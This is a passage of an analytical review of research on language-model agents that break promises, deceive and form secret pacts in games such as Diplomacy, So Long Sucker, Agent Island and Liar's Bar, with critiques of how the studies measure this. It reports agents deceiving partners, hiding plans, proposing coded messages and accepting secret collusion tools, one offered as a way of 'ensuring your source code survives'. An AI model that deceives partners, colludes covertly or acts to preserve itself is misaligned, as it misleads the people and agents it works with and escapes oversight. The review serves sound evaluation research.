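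Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With pₒ = 0.84 and κ = 0.5, pₑ is 0.68, so judges who assigned the same mix of labels at random would have agreed 68% of the time. GPT-4o's observed agreement is halfway between that and perfect agreement, but it is agreement with itself across three runs. If the model consistently misreads a certain kind of message, all three runs can make the same mistake and agree perfectly. Comparing its labels with those of experienced human players would show how often it is right.

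A judge's errors can substantially distort the measured betrayal rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge marks 90% of broken promises as broken but also marks 20% of kept promises as broken. If the true betrayal rate is b, the measured rate is 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b), or 0.2 + 0.7b.

| True betrayal rate | Measured betrayal rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 48% |

An agent that kept every promise would appear to break one in five, and an agent that betrayed twice as often as another would appear to betray only 1.4 times as often. With the same errors, the published rates of 35.2% and 51.2% would correspond to true rates of about 22% and 45%.

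The ranking in this example stays correct because the judge's error rates are the same for every agent. But the judge might wrongly mark 10% of one agent's kept promises as broken and 30% of another's, perhaps because the second agent writes more vaguely. If both agents actually break 20% of their promises, their measured rates would then be 26% and 42%. Using an LLM judge to detect secret pacts has the same problem, but a pledge to vote against a named player is easier to score.

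### Promises that the experimenter assigns

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of interpretation by assigning each agent its promise. They tested nine models in six one-shot games, with groups of three to five players. The prompt gives each agent the rules, the action it has "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements. The agent then chooses its real action in private, and any difference from its announcement counts as a lie.

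Three of the games offer two choices, such as whether to volunteer for a costly task. The other three offer six, such as how many fish to take from a shared lake. Because the rules fix every payoff, the researchers could list every distinct set of announcements and calculate what each player would gain by deviating. If a is the set of announced actions and uᵢ is player i's payoff, the incentive to deviate is

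Γᵢ(a) = max uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)

where the maximum is over player i's possible actions aᵢ′, and a₋ᵢ is what the others announced. The formula assumes that the others keep their word. Shi and colleagues then classify each lie by its effect on the agent and on the group:

| Type of lie | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Same or higher | 72.9% |
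| Selfish | Higher | Lower | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Same or lower | Higher | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Same or lower | Same or lower | 19.3% |

Some of these lies hurt nobody. In the Weakest Link game, a player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice the player's own effort. If an agent has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2, it earns 6 − 10 = −4 by keeping its word. If it cuts its effort to 2, it earns 6 − 4 = 2, and the others' payoffs don't change because the group's minimum is still 2. This is a win-win lie. In the Public Goods game with three players, an agent that withholds five promised tokens gains 2.5 while each of the others loses 2.5, so the lie is selfish. A Diplomacy betrayal rate does not distinguish harmless breaches from harmful ones.

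Models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. If every announcement came up equally often, an agent that ignored its own announcements would deviate more often than this average, in 66.7% of scenarios across the six games. Because it would sometimes match its announcement by chance, it would deviate in 50% of scenarios in the two-choice games and 83.3% in the six-choice games. GPT-5-mini also deviated in 66.7% of scenarios.

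The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated 20,428 lies for awareness on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 means the reasoning never mentions the announcement and 5 means it treats the lie as a strategy. For most models, most lies scored 1 or 2, and 83.3% of GPT-5-mini's scored 1. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking came from pursuing payoff without reflection, not from deliberate deception. However, the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so an agent may have noticed the contradiction without writing it down.

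The agents also had little reason to regard the announcements as their own. In the master's thesis *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) let agents write their own announcements in repeated games after a private planning stage. These agents planned more than 96% of their deception in advance. When the same models talked freely in a resource-gathering simulation, they planned less than 5% of their deception in advance, although competing agents also planned to withhold information, which a count of false messages misses. Whether a model's broken promises look calculated or careless evidently depends heavily on how the experiment lets it communicate.

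### So Long Sucker and the "alliance bank"

Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reports games of So Long Sucker, where betrayal is part of winning, among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an article on the same project, describes the best-known result. Gemini offered to hold other players' chips "for safekeeping" in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return the chips once the board was clear, then declared the bank closed.

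Gifts in this game carry no conditions, so Gemini was entitled to keep the chips. But it had said it would give them back, and refusing to do so broke a promise under any of the definitions above, even though, according to the article, Gemini "never technically lied".

The project's other evidence of deception varies in quality. The logs contain 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. In one, Gemini planned to ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow while inviting Yellow to work together. Such contradictions are fairly direct evidence of deceit. A count of 237 "gaslighting phrases" by Gemini is much weaker evidence, because it comes entirely from four stock phrases ("look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" and "you're hallucinating") that a player can also use honestly.

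The project's headline is that Gemini's win rate rose from 9% in short games to 90% in long ones, which the article takes as evidence that deception becomes more effective as games grow more complex. But the 9% comes from games in which players could not talk, and the 90% from games in which they could:

| Chips per player | Gemini's win rate, silent games | Gemini's win rate, talking games |
|---|---|---|
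| 3 | 9.3% | 34.9% |
| 7 | 70.0% | 90.0% |

Gemini did better in longer games both with and without messages, and it won 70% of the long games played without them. The percentages are consistent with 43 games in each short condition and ten in each long one. If those counts are right, Gemini won only two more of its ten long games with messages than without, which is too small a difference to attribute to deception.

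The project's totals also seem to conflict. *Deception Scales* gives 146 games and 13,759 decisions, while the article gives 162 and 15,736. The article appears to include 16 more games, in which four copies of Gemini played one another. In those games, Gemini never mentioned an alliance bank and referred 377 times to "rotation", or taking fair turns. The article infers that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. That may be true, but the even win rates it cites aren't evidence for it, because four copies of one model must average 25% each however they behave.

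A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* adds games between one human and three AI players. Between 19 January and 19 February 2026, people completed 605 of these games and won 535, or 88.4%. (The stated total of 698 games is unexplained, since 605 and 146 make 751.) The article concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not on humans. The models played badly against people, but the phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times in these games, so they barely tested whether a person would fall for the scheme. Most people who started a game also left before anyone was eliminated, and some of them may have been losing.

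### Humans and models as partners

Agents' rates are easier to interpret alongside human rates. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. The rules given to the agents state that deals are non-binding.

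In *Cooperate to Compete*, 40 people from a university played 82 games, each against three LLM agents drawn from six models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only LLM agents. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 77.7%, significantly more than the humans. The original abstract described humans as "significantly less reliable partners" than LLM agents in general, which these results do not support. The later conference version limits the claim to the best human players and the best model.

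The two groups also made different kinds of deal. Humans promised to send troops to an opponent's territory 0.063 times per deal, compared with 0.382 times for agents. If promises that require action are harder to keep, as the Diplomacy results suggest, the humans' deals were easier to honour.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its agreements but sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning. An agent can mislead a partner about its objective or its opinion of a third player and still keep every agreement. In another experiment, researchers prompted agents to deceive when necessary. The agents' deception rate rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, but their follow-through rate fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%, so counting only broken promises would have missed most of the change.

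Prompting the agents to deceive raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, though prompting them to bargain harder raised it almost as much, to 30.9%. In both cases the agents followed their operator's instructions, and the rules allowed what they did.

The word "collude" in the logs could mislead an investigator. The agents' prompt names the tool for private conversation "Collude", and the game history records that one commander "colluded" with another. Every player may use this tool on every turn. A search for the word would flag every negotiation in the experiment, including those that ended without a deal.

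### Whether permitted betrayal matters

None of the betrayals in these language-model experiments broke the game's rules. The argument for taking them seriously is that they may reveal how agents behave outside the game. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a harmless-looking game is enough to bring out deception that a model would refuse if asked directly. Safety tests that rely on direct requests would then miss it. Duffy and colleagues similarly see promise tracking as a way to study how models reconcile their stated intentions with conflicting incentives. A company whose agent negotiates with suppliers, for example, would want to know whether the agent keeps its promises when it gets a better offer.

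One defence of these agents is that the games allow them to break promises. Every player can know from the rules that promises are not binding, and the prompts reward winning, not honesty. In the Diplomacy prompt, the goal is to control 18 supply centres, and "Nothing else will do." A poker player who bluffs may be scrupulous in business, and an agent that betrays an ally in So Long Sucker may likewise have simply understood the game.

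The disagreement depends on whether agents behave differently when the rules don't permit betrayal, and these experiments cannot settle it because they all permit betrayal. O'Neill and colleagues suggest a version of their game that forbids or penalises broken agreements, which would begin to test this.

None of the Diplomacy experiments described here told agents not to form alliances. No-press games come closest, but they remove the means of negotiating, so an agent has no instruction to disobey. When Duffy and colleagues ran two models this way, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when messages were allowed. Duffy's team had hypothesised that good relationships make a player reluctant to take territory from its allies. To test obedience, researchers would need to leave the private channel open, tell agents not to make agreements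 through it, and see whether they make any.

One exchange in the Diplomacy logs resembles a deal that human organisers prohibit. Playing Russia, o3 had nearly eliminated Turkey, played by Kimi-K2. It asked Turkey to disband its last fleet in return for an honourable exit and a promise that Turkey would not be "pestered in any future games". Turkey accepted and also passed on information about Italy. Honouring that promise could break an event rule like webDiplomacy's ban on predetermined alliances. The benchmark had no such rule, and its design gave neither agent a way to remember the deal in another game.

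## Voting pacts in elimination and hidden-role games

Promises in Diplomacy are hard to score because many don't name a specific move. In an elimination game, a promise usually concerns one vote for or against a named player, so a researcher can check it against the ballots. It is harder to tell whether players who vote together agreed to.

### How a voting pact works

In Agent Island, Murphy's *Survivor*-style game, agents can make pacts in private conversations before each round's speeches and secret vote. They take turns choosing a partner, in random order, so a popular agent may hold several conversations in one round. If agents tie for the most votes, the program eliminates one at random.

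A pact gains power as the group shrinks. Two allies hold only two of the seven votes in the first round, but once three players remain, any two who vote together will remove the third. A pact can also lose a finalist votes, because the players it removed form the final jury.

In one published game, an agent called ZJLW began by asking XTFR to "ally up" and vote against the same player. XTFR offered a narrower deal in which neither would vote against the other that round and both would vote against whoever gave the weakest speech. ZJLW accepted. By the third round, XTFR and PXBB had also agreed not to vote against each other. Another agent, QSZX, pointed out in its speech that XTFR and PXBB were using nearly identical phrases, and called this "coordination pretending to be principle". XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW then eliminated QSZX with three of the five votes. XTFR and PXBB both gave the accusation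 as a reason.

The rules allowed players to make deals, vote together and vote against their allies. By their own accounts, XTFR and PXBB voted against the same player in four of the five rounds, but PXBB described its agreements as "guardrails, not a bloc". In the last elimination, both voted against ZJLW, XTFR's first ally, and PXBB then won. Even that vote may not have broken a promise, because XTFR had written exceptions into its deal with ZJLW.

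### Jurors who favour their own company's models

Murphy also tested whether jurors prefer finalists from their own provider, the company that developed the model. The test covers final votes in which the two finalists came from different providers. Each juror contributes two observations, one for each finalist, to this regression:

yᵢⱼ = αₚ + β sᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if juror i voted for finalist j and 0 if not, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the two share a provider. Each finalist's provider p has a separate baseline, αₚ, so that general popularity isn't mistaken for favouritism by jurors from the same provider. The coefficient β measures the same-provider preference, and εᵢⱼ is the variation the other terms don't explain. Murphy's standard errors allow for correlation between votes in the same game.

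Across 3,601 observations, or about 1,800 votes, β was 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 11.8. A second regression estimated the preference separately for each provider:

| Finalist's provider | Same-provider preference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
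| Anthropic | +3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others | +3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Only OpenAI's interval excludes zero. Murphy says the effect is concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI finalists, but the Google and xAI estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from Anthropic's or from no preference.

The pooled figure also overstates how far a juror departs from neutrality. When an OpenAI model faces a Google model, the regression compares OpenAI jurors with all other jurors, including Google jurors, who may favor the Google model. The preference is probably between 4 and 8 points when measured against jurors with no link to either finalist.

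A lean of this size rarely changes the winner. If the other four jurors are each equally likely to vote either way, the fifth juror decides the result 37.5% of the time. An 8.3-point lean by that juror toward one finalist would therefore raise that finalist's chance of winning by about 3 points.

### Is same-provider voting a pact?

Murphy's result does not show that the models agreed to anything. The game hides their identities behind random labels, and the regression uses only votes and providers, not the private conversations. Murphy leaves the question of whether groups of collaborating models emerge for later work. Agent Island also has no rule against voting for a model from the same company, so even an explicit deal to do so would be a legitimate alliance.

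The labels hide the finalists' names but not their writing style. A juror might favour a finalist because it recognises prose similar to its own, which would be a kind of loyalty without an agreement. Or it might find that style of argument more convincing without recognising who wrote it. LLM judges have a known tendency to prefer their own output, and a juror is in effect an LLM judge reading two closing speeches.

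Ordinary play could produce the same pattern. Models from one company may reason alike and so choose the same targets early on, become allies and reward each other at the end. QSZX's accusation, which concerns a single game, has the same problem. XTFR and PXBB may have planned their shared phrases, copied them from each other or arrived at them through similar training. The published excerpts don't identify which models were playing.

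The changing pool of models may also explain some of the apparent favouritism. Murphy dropped some models over time for weak performance, cost or unreliability. If OpenAI had both more models and stronger ones in the pool during some period, its finalists would have faced more OpenAI jurors in the same period that they deserved more votes. The regression has a baseline for each company but not for each model or period, so some of those deserved votes would appear as favouritism.

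Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with the existing logs and a few reruns. A neutral model could paraphrase both finalists' speeches before the jurors vote again. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause. If it persisted, researchers could next search the private conversations for deals and add a baseline for each model.

### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament

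Computer programs formed a much clearer bloc in 2004, at a tournament held for the 20th anniversary of Robert Axelrod's contests in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each normally scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

A University of Southampton team led by Nicholas Jennings entered 60 of the 223 programs. Each began a match with a set sequence of five to ten moves as a secret signal to other Southampton programs. When two of them recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected, so the chosen winner scored 5 points a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. The sacrificial programs defected against outsiders to hold down the outsiders' scores. Southampton took the top three places, while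 many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

The organisers allowed multiple entries, so the team broke no rule. An event rule against playing for another entrant would have banned the scheme.

The Southampton programs had a prior plan and could recognise one another, and some of them gave up their own scores. Murphy's data show none of this. An Agent Island juror has already lost, so it sacrifices nothing by favouring a finalist. It would be stronger evidence of a bloc if agents spared models from their own company in the elimination rounds even when this hurt their own chances, but Murphy's regression does not cover those votes.

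### How a bloc distorts a rating

Murphy ranks the models with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each one a skill λ. The probability that model i wins a game among the players in set I is

P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

where the sum runs over every player j in I. A player's skill is the same whoever else is at the table. The formula has no place for a player who wants somebody else to win.

Suppose seven equally able agents each have a skill of 1, so each wins one game in seven. Agent B then starts helping agent A win, so A wins two games in seven and B wins none. If they always play together, the model fits these results by giving A a skill of 2 and B a skill near 0. It would then predict that A wins 25% of its games against six ordinary opponents without B, but A would still win only 14%.

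Agent Island limits the problem by drawing the seven models at random and never seating two copies of one model. But models from the same company will meet more often if that company has more models in the pool, and 11 of the 49 were OpenAI's. OpenAI also had the strongest same-provider preference. Its models took the top three places, with estimated skills of 5.64 for GPT-5.5, 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for GPT-5.3-codex.

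Favouritism among jurors probably explains little of that lead. Jurors from other companies chose an OpenAI finalist about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic finalists and 41% for Google and xAI finalists. Murphy acknowledges that the same-provider result casts doubt on the assumption behind the ratings.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) checked a similar assumption in a tournament of ten models across 22 social games. It rated models on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other, and compared predicted with observed win rates against strong, similar and weak opponents. The two were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 comparisons. This suggests that the predictions hold across opponents of different strengths, but the check would miss a bloc of models from one company because it did not group opponents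 by developer. The ten models came from three developers, so the same records could be used to test for such a bloc.

### Declared allies and the chance baseline

Two of the 22 games are about forming coalitions. In Survivor, six players vote one another out until three are left, and a jury chooses the winner. In Dead Last, a player leaves only if a strict majority votes against it. The last three players share 100 points if they all propose the same division, and otherwise get nothing.

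He and colleagues had an LLM judge read 4,769 speeches from 240 of these games and label two kinds of statement. In the first, the speaker declares an alliance with a named player, and keeps it if its next vote spares that player. In the second, the speaker calls on the group to vote against a named player, and keeps to the call by voting that way itself. Speakers followed their own calls 83% of the time, compared with 25% for random votes. Across the ten models, they spared about 92% of their declared allies.

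A random vote spares a declared ally 73% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. With six players left, each voter has five possible targets and would miss any particular one 80% of the time by chance. With four left, the chance of a miss is 67%. A random vote is much less likely to hit one named target.

One correction is to measure how far a model gets from chance to perfect reliability, as a fraction of the total distance. If k is the kept rate and c is the chance baseline, this fraction is (k − c) / (1 − c), the same adjustment Cohen's kappa makes for agreement between judges. The table shows the results for four of the models, using the overall baselines of 73% and 25%.

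| Model | Allies spared | Adjusted for chance | Own vote calls followed | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% (of 322) | 93% | 92% (of 319) | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83% (of 23) | 37% | 86% (of 93) | 81% |
| Gemma3-4B | 79% (of 34) | 22% | 59% (of 137) | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83% (of 18) | 37% | 82% (of 182) | 76% |

Judging by the raw rates, Gemma3-4B seems much better at sparing allies than at following its own calls, but the adjustment reverses that order. Its 79% rests on only 34 declarations, and random voting could easily produce that rate, as well as those for GPT-4o and Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5-mini made about 40% of the declarations that He and colleagues could check, which pulls the average up.

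The judge's reliability is less of a concern here than in Diplomacy, because two other labelling methods, one based on fixed sentence patterns, gave kept rates within 2 points of the judge's. People confirmed 34 of 40 labels that the sentence patterns had missed.

Even an adjusted rate doesn't measure loyalty directly. An agent that calls for a vote against P4 probably wants P4 gone, so it gives up nothing by voting that way. Switching to a different target after making a call can also be good teamwork. In a study by He and colleagues, strong models dropped their own target when another player's call gained more support, whereas weak models tended to vote for someone nobody had named.

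The other players' votes are better evidence that talking creates coalitions. After a call, 65% of those votes went to the named player, compared with 24% by chance. To test whether discussion mattered, He and colleagues replayed the games without it, with the same models in the same seats. In Survivor, the share of ballots cast for the eliminated player fell from 78% to 62%. Random voting would still give 55%, because the player with the most votes is the one eliminated. In Dead Last, the share of finals in which all three players proposed the same division fell from 40% to 2%.

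### "Buddy betrayal" in the Elimination Game

The "buddy betrayal rate" in lechmazur's Elimination Game and a companion chart of how often each model is the victim also need a baseline. Both treat any partner from a private chat as a "buddy", even one that refused every offer, so a vote can count as a betrayal without breaking a promise.

If betrayal means voting against a chat partner, the betrayal rate also depends on how long a model survives. A random vote targets a particular partner 14% of the time with eight players left and 50% of the time with three. A strong model plays more late rounds, so it would show a higher betrayal rate than a weak one even if both voted at random. The benchmark's description gives no chance baseline for either chart.

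The Elimination Game's logs contain deliberate betrayals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called P8 its closest ally and then wrote that it had to break the alliance because P8 was too strong to face in the final. The logs also contain attempts at secret codes. Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed "encrypted communication through subtle references" and began to describe its plans as chess moves. The game has no rule against codes, but using them would be cheating in some hidden-role games.

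### Secret teams that the rules create

Because the rules of a hidden-role game make teammates secret allies, an investigator looking for a breach has to examine how they communicate.

In the hidden-role board game Secret Hitler, set in Germany in 1932, a majority of "liberals" tries to identify a secret team of "fascists", one of whom is Hitler. Each round, the players elect a President and a Chancellor. The President draws three policy tiles, secretly discards one and passes the other two to the Chancellor, who discards one and enacts the other. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected Chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted.

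The President and Chancellor may both lie about the tiles they saw. But one website where people play the game disables their chat while they choose, and *The Rules of Secret Hitler*, which it publishes, states that hinting at one's tiles by selecting them in an unusual way "violates the spirit of the game". For example, a President who shuffles the tiles and discards one without looking may be telling the Chancellor that all three are the same. *The Unofficial Secret Hitler Strategy Guide*, from tartanllama.xyz, more firmly forbids verbal and non-verbal communication between the two while they discard.

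Players can still communicate through their choice of tiles. According to the website's glossary, in larger games where Hitler doesn't know the other fascists, Hitler may pass one tile of each kind to see whether the Chancellor enacts the fascist one. Bridge makes a similar distinction between information from the plays themselves and information from the manner of playing them.

| What a player does | Status |
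|---|---|
| Lies about the tiles after enacting a policy | Legal play |
| Passes one tile of each kind to test the Chancellor | Legal signal |
| Uses an odd selection procedure to reveal the tiles | Breach |
| Names a fascist after being executed | Breach, because executed players may not chat |
| Admits to being a fascist during open discussion | Blunder |

The admission in the last row may do more damage than either breach, though mostly to the speaker's own team, but no rule prevents a player from telling the truth in open discussion.

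### Blunders by language-model agents

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested language models at Secret Hitler. Models on the fascist team often revealed hidden information by accident and struggled to keep up a deception over several rounds. Prompting them to reason before acting or to keep an internal memory lowered fascist win rates by as much as 23.2%.

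These experiments could not show whether the models would cheat. The software gives each agent a list of valid moves and lets it speak only in set discussion phases, so a President cannot use an unusual selection procedure. Also, in the main comparison, each model played with four agents whose messages were written by a language model but whose moves followed a script, so a secret code could not have changed how they played.

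The scripted opponents also make the win rates hard to interpret. The model R1 Distill 70B won 97.0% of its games as Hitler, compared with 54.5% for experienced humans playing one another. Bauer attributes the high figure to the model's habits happening to suit the role, since Hitler does best by seeming agreeable until the others elect him. Bauer's measure of successful concealment also needs care, because an agent can score well early on simply because nobody has evidence about it yet. After each round, the software privately asks every player to guess the others' roles, and it counts "unknown" as a full success for the hidden player.

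In the hidden-role games run by He and colleagues, some models voted against their own teammates. As a werewolf, Qwen3-1.7B cast 36% of its votes against its partner, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from random voting and none for GPT-5-mini. A skilled werewolf sometimes votes against a partner to gain the villagers' trust, but Qwen3-1.7B was the lowest-rated model in the tournament, so confusion is a more likely explanation.

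Teammates can also fail because they cannot divide up the work privately. In Resistance, two hidden "Spies" try to sabotage missions, and if both sabotage the same one, they may expose each other. GPT-5-mini wrote itself a strategy guide that told a Spy to sabotage every mission that included both Spies. With the guide, both Spies sabotaged the same mission 38 times, compared with 15 without it, and they won only 1 game in 60.

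The majority can also blunder by revealing what it knows. In Chameleon, players give clues to prove they know a secret word, while one player, the Chameleon, tries to blend in without knowing it. GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but it named the word in 96% of the later discussions while explaining its suspicions. When no clue had given the word away, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if a player had named it and 15% of the time if nobody had. Some of these leaks may be due to the prompt, which did not warn players that the Chameleon could read their messages.

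### Choosing to join the secret team

Most hidden-role games assign players to teams, but *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff et al., 2026) lets each of five agents secretly choose, before each mission, to be a "cooperator" or a "defector". The defectors then learn everyone's role, but the cooperators do not. Two defectors can therefore become allies without exchanging a message. They earn a bonus if they play enough sabotage cards, or if the group ends the mission early, as long as the cooperators do not correctly accuse either of them.

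Across twelve models, the share of choices to cooperate ranged from 95% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. But the rules let players choose the defector role and award extra points for it, so choosing it doesn't break the rules. A breach would require something like a message that only the other defector could read, and the game has no channel for one.

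Comparing settings reveals more about the models' judgement. Olson and colleagues kept the mechanics the same and changed only the story, from a fantasy quest to hospital care, policing and other realistic settings. Claude 3.7 cooperated in 76% of its choices in the fantasy game and 100% in the hospital, while Gemma3-27B's rate fell from 85% in the fantasy game to 36% in the hospital and 12% in policing.

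Olson and colleagues found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled to play at all, and some announced "I AM A DEFECTOR!" to all the other players.

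## Offers of a secret alliance: which agents accept and which refuse

Defectors in LieCraft learn who their allies are from the game, but in the Liar's Bar experiments of Zeng and Rudzicz, an agent has to accept a secret tool, choose an ally and get that ally's agreement. The researchers recorded these decisions separately, so it is possible to see where a pact succeeds or fails before anyone plays a card.

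### From an offer to an active pact

Each offer was for either the secret channel or the secret hint, which gives both partners strategic advice at the start of each round. The hint is less obviously a pact, because a player could use advice without a partner. Zeng and Rudzicz count it as one because the agent must share it with a partner who agrees, and because the advice includes never challenging each other.

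An alliance forms in three steps:

1. One agent, the initiator, reads a description of the tool and accepts or refuses. The adoption rate is the share of these offers that it accepts.
2. If it accepts, it names a partner from a list that shows which model each player is. The order of the list changes at random with every offer.
3. The chosen partner receives an invitation and decides for itself. The tool becomes active only if both agents accept.

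The initiator's standard offer describes the tool as "unfair to other players", but the partner's invitation to share the hint never includes the word "unfair". The invitation contains a promise of an "unbeatable advantage", a request that the partner commit to protecting the initiator's bluffs, and a claim that the alliance is a path to "ensuring your source code survives". A partner that accepts has therefore had less warning that the tool is unfair, and may be responding to the survival incentive.

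### Ten of twelve models accepted

The main experiment covered twelve models from 2025 or earlier. Four were small open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and four were larger open-weight models. The researchers used the other four, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through their developers' online services. Each small model received 500 offers of each tool, and each of the others received 100.

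Ten models accepted at least 98% of the standard offers. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted none. They also refused every invitation to be a partner, even the hint invitation, which did not describe the tool as unfair.

The four small models accepted all 4,000 offers they received, but each model read the same text every time, apart from the order of the partner list. The result shows that the models respond very consistently to one prompt, but it does not show how they would respond to other offers. Zeng and Rudzicz make the same point about their own figures.

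### How one refusing model blocks alliances

An initiator's activation rate, the share of offers that lead to a working alliance, depends on the partners it chooses:

activation = a × Σⱼ sⱼbⱼ

Here a is the initiator's adoption rate, sⱼ is the share of the time it chooses partner j, and bⱼ is how often j accepts an invitation. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel. It then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 70% of the time, Gemini 28% and DeepSeek 2%. Claude always refused and the other two always agreed, so GPT-4.1's activation rate was 1 × (0.70 × 0 + 0.28 × 1 + 0.02 × 1), or 30%. For the hint, it chose Claude 97% of the time, and only 3% of its offers led to an alliance.

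| Initiator | Channel: accepted | Channel: activated | Hint: accepted | Hint: activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that the safety of a group of agents depends on which models are in it, not only on how often each would refuse. A model that refuses blocks alliances only if other models choose it as a partner. If GPT-4.1 had chosen at random, 67% of its offers would have led to an alliance. Among the larger open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B refused as consistently as Claude did but blocked no alliances, because no other model ever chose it.

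The protection would also be fragile in practice. These rates are based on one invitation per offer. If GPT-4.1 could have invited another player after Claude refused, its second invitation would have succeeded, because Gemini and DeepSeek accepted every invitation. A refusing model would offer more protection if it could warn the other players, but here it could only accept or refuse.

The choice of partner is also evidence on whether models favour others from the same developer, as some Agent Island jurors seem to. For the channel, LLaMA-3-8B always chose LLaMA-3.1-8B, which chose it back 53% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. Zeng and Rudzicz suggest that this reflects a preference for the same model family. For the hint, however, LLaMA-3.1-8B chose LLaMA-3-8B only 19% of the time and Mistral 75% of the time, so a general preference for the same family does not fit both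 results.

### Six wordings of one offer

The researchers rewrote the offer five times, without changing the tools, to find out what the refusals depended on. The table shows how often the two refusing models accepted.

| Wording | Claude: channel | Claude: hint | Qwen: channel | Qwen: hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: from the designer, called unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral: no mention of unfairness or of harming others | 100% | 49% | 58% | 90% |
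| No designer: the agent finds the tool, still called unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No "unfair" label: still describes fighting other players | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Four ethical concerns listed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethical concerns and penalties listed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude went from never accepting the channel to always accepting it. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that it had refused because of conspicuous warning signs in the text, not because it had weighed what the tool does. They consider the neutral wording the more realistic test because someone supplying a collusive tool has no reason to label it unfair.

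A more charitable reading is that the neutral offer gives the agent less reason to object. It describes a private channel for exchanging information and coordinating with another player, which many games allow, and leaves out the statements that the tool is unfair and can help to eliminate opponents. Claude also kept refusing when only the word "unfair" was missing, which suggests that it was responding to the described harm rather than to that word. But the neutral offer still mentions that other players don't know about the tool, and an agent that thought about a four-player contest with one survivor could work out that those players would lose from it.

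The rewritten prompts change more than one thing at a time. According to an appendix, the version without the "unfair" label keeps the mention of the designer, but the printed prompt removes that too. The version meant to remove the designer also describes the tool as unfair twice instead of once. Only the standard wording mentions the designer, so no version tests the designer's backing without the warnings.

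Most of the ten accepting models still accepted almost every offer when the wording was neutral or omitted the designer or the label. According to Zeng and Rudzicz, the larger models accepted almost nothing when the offer listed explicit ethical concerns, with or without penalties, so the penalties could not lower their rates further. Small models responded less. Mistral-7B's adoption rate fell from 100% to 81.2% when the offer listed ethical concerns, and to 42.4% when it also listed disqualification, lost points and other penalties.

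Even these refusals may be a form of compliance, because the prompt strongly hints at the expected answer by including the statement that the agent has "realised" the tool raises ethical concerns. The standard offer hints at acceptance, because the designer has chosen to give the agent something useful.

### Harmless tools as a control

Zeng and Rudzicz used two harmless tools to test whether agents accept any tool they are offered. They described both as neutrally as the collusive tools and made them available to every player on equal terms. One summarised the cards and bluffs seen so far, and the other gave general advice on how to play.

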